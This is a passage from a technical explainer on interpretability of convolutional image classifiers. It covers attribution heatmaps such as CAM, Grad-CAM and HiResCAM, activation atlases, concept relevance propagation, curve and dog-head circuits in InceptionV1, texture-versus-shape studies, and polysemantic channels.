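The estimate is exact if the score is a weighted sum of the activations, but several nonlinear layers usually lie between the activations and the score. Suppose those layers multiply the activations of two neurons, and both activations are 3. The score is 9, but the formula credits each neuron with 9, for a total of 18. There is also no obviously correct way to divide the credit, because it depends on which neuron is raised from 0 to 3 first. Raising the first one changes nothing while the other is still at 0, and raising the second then adds all 9 points.

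The article acknowledges this "path-dependence" and says no attribution method is clearly right. It describes attribution between adjacent layers as reliable because the relationship there is nearly linear. For layers further apart, it reports that attribution to the output has been much more consistent from high-level features than from the input, but it bases this on the researchers' experience and gives no measurements.

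Max pooling causes a more practical problem, because the whole gradient goes to the most active neuron in each window and none goes to a neighbour that was almost as active. For heatmaps, the researchers instead divide the gradient in proportion to activation. In a window containing 5, 4, 1 and 0, the neurons receive 50%, 40%, 10% and 0% of the gradient. This makes the heatmaps less noisy, but the resulting values are no longer the network's true gradients.

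### The Labrador's floppy ears

The article's main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, for which "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both plausible labels. For the position display, the program computes the effect of each position on all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into colours. Pointing at a position brings up the classes it supports most. However, the network detects many things at each position, so you can't tell from the position's total whether the ear, the fur or something else was responsible.

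The channel display separates these detectors. It ranks the channels by their contribution and shows their feature visualisations, so a user can see that floppy-ear detectors supported "Labrador retriever". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that detecting a floppy ear can also raise the probability of "beagle", another breed with such ears. Subtracting each channel's contribution to "tiger cat" from its contribution to "Labrador retriever" shows which channels favoured the dog over the cat.

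The ranking does not show where the ears were. To see that, the user has to point at a channel to lay its map over the photograph. The same calculation works between hidden layers, with the activation of a later channel replacing the class score. A user can then select a channel and see which channels in earlier layers contributed to it.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

In some networks, a heatmap of the position totals follows exactly from the way the network computes its scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied classifiers that end with global average pooling. This operation replaces each map in the last convolutional layer with its average, and each class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. With N positions, a weight w_ck from channel k to class c, and no bias, the score is

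$$s_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}A[i,j,k]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w_{ck}\,A[i,j,k]$$

The second form only changes the order of addition. Its inner sum gives one number per position, and these numbers make up the class activation map, usually abbreviated to CAM:

$$M_c[i,j]=\sum_k w_{ck}\,A[i,j,k]$$

The average of the map is exactly the class score, so positions with larger values contributed more to the score. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the rounded upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

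CAM is a special case of activation times gradient. Raising any neuron in channel k by one unit raises that channel's average by 1/N and the score by w_ck/N, so the neuron's attribution is w_ck·A[i,j,k]/N. Summing these attributions over channels gives M_c/N. Summing them over positions instead gives w_ck times the average of channel k, which is the channel's exact contribution to the score.

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the channels by w_ck alone. This ranking shows how much a class depends on a channel in general, but not how much the channel contributed in one photograph. Channels for dog faces and body fur ranked highly for "lakeland terrier", and channels for sofas, tables and fireplaces ranked highly for "living room". A fireplace channel keeps its rank even when the photograph shows a living room without a fireplace and the channel contributes nothing to the score.

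The derivation requires the pooling layer. To use CAM on other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers and retrain, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by obtaining the channel weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_{ck}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A[i,j,k]}\qquad\qquad L_c[i,j]=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_{ck}\,A[i,j,k]\Big)$$

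In a network with global average pooling, every gradient in channel k equals w_ck/N, so their average is also w_ck/N. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM divided by N, and rescaling the map for display removes this constant. Grad-CAM generalises CAM in this sense. It also works without retraining for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about an image.

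The ReLU removes positions with negative totals, which often belong to other objects in the photograph. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rate was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it.

Unlike P_c, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions before multiplying by the activations. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at each of two positions, with a gradient of 2 at the first and −1 at the second. Activation times gradient gives 8 and −4, so the second position lowered the score. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives 2 at both positions, and the heatmap shows them as raising the score equally.

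Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed omitting the average, which gives P_c again, and called the method HiResCAM. They proved that it is exact at the last convolutional layer of any network in which one fully connected layer turns that layer's activations into class scores. In such a network, each class score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, plus a constant. In networks with global average pooling, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet, all three methods give the same map at that layer. In networks that end in several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to be exact.

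Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using networks for which HiResCAM is exact. For most kinds of object, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. In a modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly better with outlines drawn by people, with an average IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1%. So a heatmap can look more convincing but show less accurately how the network computed the score. Even an exact map assigns contributions only to positions in the layer, which may not correspond to the pixels beneath them.

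### Position vectors from a million images

A grid of pictures shows the combinations of channels in one photograph. To find out which combinations are common, Carter and colleagues recorded one position vector from each of one million ImageNet photographs, at a random position away from the edges. They arranged the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tends to place similar vectors close together. Then they divided the map into square cells, averaged the vectors in each cell, and made one picture from each average. They call the result an activation atlas.

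"Activation Atlas" compares channels to letters, which are easier to understand once you have seen the words they form. In its atlas of a middle layer of InceptionV1, one area shows animal heads. The areas below it show fur and animals' backs, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. Other areas show lettering, people and fruit.

The atlas also labels each cell with the class its vectors support most, based on their average attributions. Many of the watery cells support "starfish" or "sea lion" although their pictures show no animal. In the middle layer, sand and water occupy separate cells that both support "sandbar", but in the last layer one cell combines them. The labels are less reliable in early layers, where a texture's effect depends on its surroundings and much of it cancels out in the average.

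An atlas can show which patterns contribute to a single class. At a middle layer, the cells that support "fireboat" fall into groups that look like windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the other patterns to tell the two apart.

Some of the cells suggested mistakes the network might make. One cell supported "baseball" most but also supported "great white shark". Its picture could show either the red stitching on a baseball or a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer was "baseball".

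Carter and colleagues then tested several such substitutions with ten patches each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong class in about two out of five images, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. People came up with the patches by looking at the atlas, so this is good evidence that the atlas had revealed something about the network. But the success rate is not typical of all pairs of classes, since many comparisons suggested no effective patch, and the researchers tested only one network.

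An atlas preserves which channels were active together, but it discards where in the photograph each vector came from and what was next to it. Averaging can also hide a rare pattern within a cell, and the layout depends on the UMAP settings and the cell size. An atlas also doesn't show combinations of channels that the network might produce but that were absent from the sample.

### What the totals leave out

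Even together, the position totals and the channel totals can fail to distinguish two different images. Take a layer with two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for ears and one for wheels. The first image has an ear on the left and a wheel on the right, and the second has them the other way round. If every gradient is 1, the attributions equal the activations:

```
          first image      second image
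          ear  wheel       ear  wheel
left       1     0          0     1
right      0     1          1     0
```

In both images, the column totals are 1 for ears and 1 for wheels, and the row totals are 1 for the left and 1 for the right. The two images therefore have the same heatmap and the same ranking of detectors, and nothing computed from these totals can distinguish them. Even an atlas that included every position could not distinguish them, because both images contain the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

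In a layer of any size, different attributions can have the same totals. For any two positions and two channels, the four attributions form a square. Adding an amount to each of two opposite corners and subtracting it from each of the other two changes the attributions but leaves every position and channel total the same. With N positions and C channels, the totals provide only N + C − 1 independent numbers, because the position totals and the channel totals must add up to the same sum. For the 14×14×512 tensor, that is 707 numbers for 100,352 attributions.

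Totals can also hide opposing effects. A channel that adds 5 to the score at one position and subtracts 5 at another has a total of zero, so it ranks alongside channels that were never active.

How much this loss matters depends on the question. If the network ends with global average pooling, the two images in the example get the same class scores, so the totals fully account for the scores, but they don't show where the ear was. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both ways of adding up the attributions "extremely lossy", but warns that inspecting individual neurons would overwhelm the user.

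### Grouping the neurons of one image

The article's answer is to replace the natural slices with a small number of groups, each of which combines a set of places with a set of channels. It first flattens the activation tensor into a matrix V with one row for each position and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates V by the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

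$$V\approx SD,\qquad\text{choosing } S,D\ge 0 \text{ to minimise } \lVert V-SD\rVert^{2}$$

With r groups, S has r columns and D has r rows. Column g of S maps where group g is active, and row g of D lists how strongly each channel belongs to the group. Feature visualisation can turn that row of D into a picture. Six groups would reduce the 14×14×512 tensor to 4,248 numbers.

In the ear-and-wheel example, two groups are enough to reproduce each image exactly. They are "ear, left" and "wheel, right" for the first image, and "wheel, left" and "ear, right" for the second. Using fewer groups loses detail. With one group, keeping the ear and dropping the wheel gives a squared error of 1, and so does replacing all four entries with 0.5.

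Non-negative factorisation suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. Because the groups can only add to one another, the approximation is less efficient, but the researchers found the groups more independent and easier to interpret. They can also factorise the gradients instead, to emphasise what would change the output, or the attributions, to emphasise what produced it.

Attribution also works for groups. The program multiplies each group's share of the activations by the gradients and adds up the results. In one run on a middle layer for the puppy and kitten, it divided the activations into six groups. The two groups furthest to the left each added about 3.75 to the Labrador score, while the group furthest to the right lowered that score by 2.1 and raised the tiger-cat score by 0.8. Each group also has a map showing where it was active and a picture showing what it contained.

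The main limitation is that the groups describe only one image, and another photograph needs its own factorisation. To find out how often a group occurs across the dataset, or whether it supports the same class elsewhere, you first have to match it to groups from other images. Later methods are designed to find units that keep their meaning across a whole dataset. One of them divides the activation space into several subspaces, although Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, note that its explanations can be hard for people to understand.

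### A heatmap for each channel

Channels already keep the same index from one image to the next. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep the channels as units and make a separate heatmap for each. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class score and passes it backwards through the network. If neuron j has relevance R_j, and its input i has activation a_i and weight w_ij, then the input receives

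$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{m}a_m\,w_{mj}}\;R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 to its activation. The inputs then receive relevances of 6 and 2. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and passes it on in the same way, so the total stays the same down to the pixels.

Concept relevance propagation adds a step at a chosen layer of the backward pass, setting the relevance of every channel except one to zero before continuing to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows the image regions through which that channel affected the class. Because the rule passes relevance on in fixed proportions, the heatmaps for all the channels in the layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. The values in each heatmap sum to that channel's contribution.

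Unlike the totals, these heatmaps differ between the two images in the ear-and-wheel example. The heatmap for the ear channel is bright on the left in the first image and on the right in the second.

Achtibat and colleagues add example images to show what a channel stands for. They choose the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a particular class, rather than those that activate it most, and display only the relevant parts. The same channel can therefore have different examples for different classes.

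For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether colour or shape mattered. The separate channel heatmaps link the head to the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels, and the body to two "dots" channels. The dotted texture contributed most. The "red spot" channel was also relevant at a red stripe in the tail, which was not obvious in the ordinary heatmap. The channel names are the researchers' interpretations of example images.

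Unlike the channel maps, these heatmaps show whether each activation counted for or against a class. In a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. The channels were active in similar places on photographs of remote controls and laptops. The two that represent round buttons counted for "remote control" and against "laptop computer", while one that represents keyboard layouts did roughly the opposite. The fourth was active in both kinds of photograph but had little or no effect on either class.

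To test whether these explanations help people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Crowd workers saw explanations of individual predictions and judged whether the border had affected them. There were 25 participants for each method, and guessing would give 50% in both columns:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
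|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation, with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The advantage was statistically significant, but participants also found these explanations the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients, another heatmap method, performed worst and were the most confident. The study supports combining separate heatmaps with example images, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for, which made the task easier than discovering one.

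The researchers found an unexpected flaw in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. The network recognised a safe in a photograph partly from a watermark, using channels that respond to thin white strokes. When they set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero one after another, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not essential. They looked for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361, and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers.

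For simplicity, the method treats each channel as a detector of one concept, which can be misleading. Channel 361 responds to watermarks, but it also helps the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads. Deleting the channel to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas and webs.

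## How do stacked layers build complex patterns from simple ones?

Every convolutional layer after the first receives only the channel maps of earlier layers, so its kernels must detect complex patterns, such as watermarks or dog heads, as combinations of simpler ones. Someone who knows what the earlier channels detect can sometimes read these combinations from the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) does this for parts of InceptionV1, and calls a set of detectors and the weights between them a circuit. Some of its circuits depend on how parts are arranged, such as windows above wheels. However, experiments on whole classifiers suggest that a network can recognise most photographs without relying much on arrangement.

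### The weights between two channels

A layer's kernels form a tensor with four axes, K[a, b, c, k], where a and b are the row and column within the kernel, c is the input channel and k is the output channel. Each pair of input and output channels has its own small grid of weights, such as 3×3, so a layer with 64 input channels and 192 output channels has 12,288 of these grids.

Each grid shows where the input pattern counts for or against the output pattern. Suppose the input channel detects wheels and the output channel detects cars. A positive weight in the bottom row means a wheel below the centre of the window raises the car channel's value. A negative weight in the top row means a wheel above the centre lowers it, and a weight near zero means a wheel at that position makes little difference.

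In a 1×1 convolution, each grid has only one weight, so the output at a position depends only on the input channels at that position. The layer can combine patterns that occur at the same position, but detecting that one pattern is above or beside another takes a larger kernel.

Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) that weights beyond the first layer make sense only once you know what the channels they connect detect. If you mislabel a channel, you will therefore misread every grid connected to it.

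### A corner from two edges

The vertical-edge and horizontal-edge channels from the earlier example can serve as inputs to a second layer that detects the top left-hand corner of a bright shape. Below are three 5×5 image patches and the values that the two channels produce at the nine central positions of each patch:

```
                  outer corner    straight edge   inner corner
image             0 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1 1       0 0 0 1 1
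                  0 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 1 1       0 0 0 1 1
                  0 0 1 1 1       0 0 1 1 1       0 0 0 1 1
                  0 0 1 1 1       0 0 1 1 1       1 1 1 1 1
                  0 0 1 1 1       0 0 1 1 1       1 1 1 1 1

vertical edge     1 1 0           3 3 0           0 3 3
                  2 2 0           3 3 0           0 2 2
                  3 3 0           3 3 0           0 1 1

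horizontal edge   1 2 3           0 0 0           0 0 0
                  1 2 3           0 0 0           3 2 1
                  0 0 0           0 0 0           3 2 1
```

A 1×1 kernel is enough to distinguish a corner from a straight edge. With a weight of 1 on both channels and a bias of −3, the result is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 at the centre of the outer corner and 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 at the centre of the straight edge. But the inner corner also gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, because both kinds of edge are present there too. The two corners differ at the neighbouring positions, which a 1×1 kernel does not read.

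At the outer corner, the vertical edge continues downwards and the horizontal edge continues to the right. At the inner corner, they continue upwards and to the left. A 3×3 kernel can test for this with a positive weight where an edge should continue and a negative weight where it should not:

```
from vertical edge    from horizontal edge
 0 -1  0               0  0  0
 0  0  0              -1  0  1
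 0  1  0               0  0  0
```

With a bias of −2, the outer corner gives (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) − 2 = 2. The straight edge gives (3 − 3) + (0 − 0) − 2 = −2, and the inner corner gives (1 − 3) + (1 − 3) − 2 = −6. The ReLU turns both negative results into 0, so only the outer corner produces a response. Each edge at that corner contributes 2, so the bias would cancel the response if either edge were missing.

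Without the ReLU between the layers, the second layer would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is the same as a single layer with a 5×5 kernel.

### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 starts in much the same way, although its weights came from training. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 channels in the network's first five layers into families of similar detectors. Most first-layer channels detect edges or contrasts between colours. The edge detectors usually come in pairs with opposite signs, like the vertical-edge kernel and the reversed version needed for the right side of the post.

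The second layer is a 1×1 convolution. Some of its channels have positive weights from both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. They also tolerate small changes in the edge's position, like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. The third layer has 3×3 kernels, which assemble short edges into longer patterns. About a quarter of its channels detect lines, and others detect corners or tiny curves. In the fourth layer, small-circle detectors combine early curves with a simpler circle detector from the third layer.

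Some channels mainly detect that something is absent. For example, almost all the large weights into one black-and-white detector in the fourth layer are negative weights from colour detectors, so any colour tends to switch it off.

A channel's interpretation can also depend on how later layers use it. The fourth layer contains channels that look like triangle detectors, but according to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, later layers often use them just to detect several edges at once or as one of many cues for the outline of a bulging shape.

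The fifth layer contains the curve channels that *Curve Detectors* tested with photographs and drawings. Each responds most strongly to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. Most of its input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the fourth layer. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve channel to a later one with the same preferred angle. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. The later channel therefore detects a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early curve channels with the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along that path. For a later channel with a different preferred angle, the whole arrangement is rotated.

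These grids simplify the network slightly. In this part of InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the layer's input to a few intermediate channels, and a 5×5 convolution then combines those. If B[c, m] is the weight from input channel c to intermediate channel m, and D[a, b, m, k] is the weight from there to output channel k, the combined weights are

$$W[a,b,c,k]=\sum_m B[c,m]\,D[a,b,m,k]$$

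The combined weights leave out the ReLU between the two convolutions, which sets negative intermediate values to zero. They are exact when every intermediate value is positive.

### Writing the weights by hand

A pattern in the weights might look meaningful without explaining much of what the channel does. To check their understanding, the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network based on their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Olah says the program recreated hundreds of channels over five layers.

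In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-written curve detectors with the trained ones on drawn curves. Both responded similarly across a range of radii and angles. The hand-written detectors worked less well across different colours and textures, which the trained network handles with additional connections.

This is strong evidence that building lines from edges and curves from lines is enough to produce the measured response to drawn curves, but it doesn't show that the trained channels do nothing else. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second pattern in the weights, but acknowledge that many smaller weights remain unexplained. Curves were also an unusually convenient case, since they are easy to draw and their detectors are close to the image. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels quite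 well, including about 80% of the channels in the early layers.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The next circuit in *Zoom In* spans four layers and detects dog heads. About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so it is useful to detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. InceptionV1 has one set of channels for heads facing left and a mirrored set for heads facing right, and keeps the two sets separate for three layers. A later channel has positive weights from both, so it responds to heads facing either way. The simplest design would instead respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

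While the two sets are separate, each inhibits the other. In a simplified example, L is the evidence for a left-facing head, R is the evidence for a right-facing one, and the next layer computes ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L). If L is 5 and R is 1, the results are 4 and 0, and a channel that adds them gets 4. If a jumble of eyes and fur gives 3 for both, both results are 0, and so is their sum. The combined channel therefore responds to either direction but not to equal evidence for both. Olah and colleagues compare this to an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

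The kernels also specify where the parts should be. Channels that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the sets for left-facing and right-facing heads join, their kernel regions extend from the centre in different directions, which brings the snouts to the same point. Detectors for parts of the head also affect the later head channels directly, bypassing the separate left and right sets.

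### Windows above wheels

The car detector comes closest to the textbook description of how a network recognises an object. It is a channel in one of InceptionV1's middle layers, and its strongest inputs are channels for wheels, windows and car bodies. Its kernels have positive weights for windows near the top and for wheels near the bottom. (In the next layer, the car feature appears across several channels that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues attributed to superposition and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), now considers ordinary composition.)

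The weights show that arrangement affects this channel. If the wheels were above the windows, both would fall where the kernel gives them smaller or negative weights. We can't tell from the weights how much the network needs this channel to classify a photograph of a car. A wheel or a patch of shiny paint is good evidence for a car wherever it appears. To test how well a network could classify images from such evidence alone, researchers built a classifier that could use arrangement only within small patches.

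### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced many of the 3×3 convolutions in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions. This limits the receptive field of each neuron in the last convolutional layer to a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. They call these networks BagNets, after older methods that treated an image as an unordered bag of local features.

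A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each image patch and uses them to score the patch for every class. The image's score for each class is the average of the patch scores over all positions, as in class activation mapping. Rearranging the patches doesn't change this average, so the network can use the arrangement of edges within a patch but not the arrangement of the patches. An image of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the score doesn't require a frame or a saddle.

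With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a standard 224×224 image, the true category was among the network's five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, this figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

The patches with the highest scores reveal some shortcuts. The networks often recognised a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because the photographs tend to show anglers holding up their catch. The networks recognised book jackets mainly by the lettering, and confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text.

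BagNets classify ImageNet photographs fairly well without using the arrangement of distant parts, but ordinary networks might still rely on it. To test this, Brendel and Bethge rearranged the local patterns in images, using a method that approximately preserves which channels are active together, and ran VGG-16 on the results. The images looked scrambled, and people found many of them hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

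They also hid parts of each photograph, first one at a time and then several together. For a BagNet, the separate effects on a class score add up exactly to the combined effect, as long as the hidden parts are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of hiding one part depended more on whether others were visible. The scrambling method doesn't work on ResNets, so the most striking result applies only to VGG-16, an older design that also appears less sensitive to arrangement.

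### Texture against shape

A photograph of a cat normally shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which redraws one image using the surface patterns of another. One of their pictures has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such images from 16 categories to people and to four networks. They then calculated how often the answer matched the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

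People chose the shape over the texture in 95.9% of these decisions, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet, which mostly classified by texture, has the same architecture as InceptionV1, the network in which researchers found the pattern of windows above wheels.

The same architecture can learn to rely on shape instead. Geirhos and colleagues redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn images followed the shape in 81% of its decisions, compared with 22% for a normally trained one. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 82.6%, again counting the five highest scores, although it had never trained on any. A normally trained ResNet-50 managed only 16.4% on the redrawn images. Without informative texture,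 the classifier needed information from a larger area, so BagNets did badly even after training on the redrawn images, with 48.9% for 33-pixel patches and 10.0% for 9-pixel patches.

The conflict test probably exaggerates the preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more area than the shape. It also copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. People may have been biased towards shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

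They instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6×6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced the texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

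| | Tiles shuffled, 3×3 | Tiles shuffled, 6×6 | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

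Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training greatly reduces their reliance on local shape. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional networks with modern training, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy on the 6×6 grid, so training isn't the whole explanation. The data also matter, since ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday objects.

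The comparison between shape and texture is less clear than it looks in the table, because the changes were not equally strong. By the paper's own measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside a single tile at only about 2% of positions, and even a network that used only small patches would have trouble with these images.

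Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that the share of shape decisions doesn't show how well a network uses either cue (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built separate test images for shape and texture and scored each by the rank of the correct category among all the network's outputs. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that used both cues better also tended to classify ordinary photographs more accurately.

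The value of 0.49 may depend on the categories Kim and colleagues tested. They deliberately chose ones with distinctive shapes or textures that networks could recognise, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so the value doesn't show that ResNet-50 treats shape and texture equally in general. Still, the two later studies make it hard to defend the claim that convolutional networks use only texture.

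### The same pieces in a different order

Recognising the outline of a wheel or an ear is still different from recognising how the parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested the latter in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network is scored correct only if it recognises both pictures, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1.2% of the time.

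BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which confirms that local patterns, including those where pieces meet, are not enough. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, so it uses a little information about the arrangement. Training on images redrawn as paintings greatly increased the preference for shape in the older conflict test but hardly changed the anagram score. That preference can evidently increase without the network getting much better at combining parts.

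The highest scores came from vision transformers trained with captions (SigLIP, 77.8%) or without labels (a version of DINOv2, 61.1%). A transformer trained on labelled images scored only 23.6%, although it was about as accurate as SigLIP on ImageNet, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the high scores.

Doshi and colleagues also found that in ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces, even in the final layer. In a transformer with a high score, the pictures of the same animal produced the more similar activations by the later layers. The comparison supports the view that ResNet-50 represents the pieces more strongly than the whole. The scores alone are weaker evidence, because the test pictures are generated paintings, and a network could fail to recognise one for reasons unrelated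 to arrangement.

These results are compatible with the circuits in InceptionV1. A class score adds up evidence from many channels, and only some of them depend on how large parts are arranged. If someone cut up a photograph of a car and shuffled the pieces, the car channel might respond weakly, but channels for wheels and windows could still contribute to the class score through other routes. To find out whether the network needs a detector, researchers have to remove it. When Olah removed the channel for right-facing heads with necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right.

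## Does each channel detect one pattern?

InceptionV1's channel for right-facing heads fits the channel hypothesis well. It responds to something a person can name, and without the channel the network misclassifies that thing. Other channels in the same network, called polysemantic, respond to several things that seem unrelated. For years, many researchers took polysemantic channels as a sign that channels are the wrong units to study. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped publish the best-known examples, argued that he and his co-authors had misread those examples.

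### Cats, cars and an unreadable last layer

The most famous polysemantic channel is channel 55 in layer mixed4e, in the later part of InceptionV1. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that it detects these separately, and "not some subtle shared feature" of cats and cars, because its feature visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

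*What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article, describes a way to test for a shared feature. If the channel detected sleekness, images generated to excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. The article reports that such experiments turned up only cats and cars. This is good evidence against sleekness, but weaker evidence against a shared feature that nobody thought to look for.

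Mixed channels make circuits much harder to read. If a channel with five meanings connects to another channel with five meanings, the single grid of weights between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and the weights don't show which ones matter.

The second example began with the car detector that looks for windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the car channel's output went to several channels that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They took this as a sign that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again. A network that had never learned to tell them apart might mix them by accident.

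The last layer looked even worse. Cammarata recalls that almost none of its channels were easily interpretable, and 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, puts the usual estimate at 5%. The middle of the network was much easier to read. For the layer mixed4c, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows channels for palm trees, wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. People could also interpret most of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, although AlexNet is a much shallower network.

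### Storing three patterns in two channels

Olah and colleagues suggested that the network has more patterns to represent than it has channels, so it represents some patterns with combinations of channels rather than one channel each. They called this superposition.

Take a layer with two channels and three patterns to represent, a terrier, a poodle and a car. The layer represents the terrier by the activations (1, 0), the poodle by (0, 1) and the car by (1, 1). Drawn as arrows on paper, the terrier points right, the poodle points up and the car points diagonally between them. If the two activations are x and y, the next layer can recover all three patterns:

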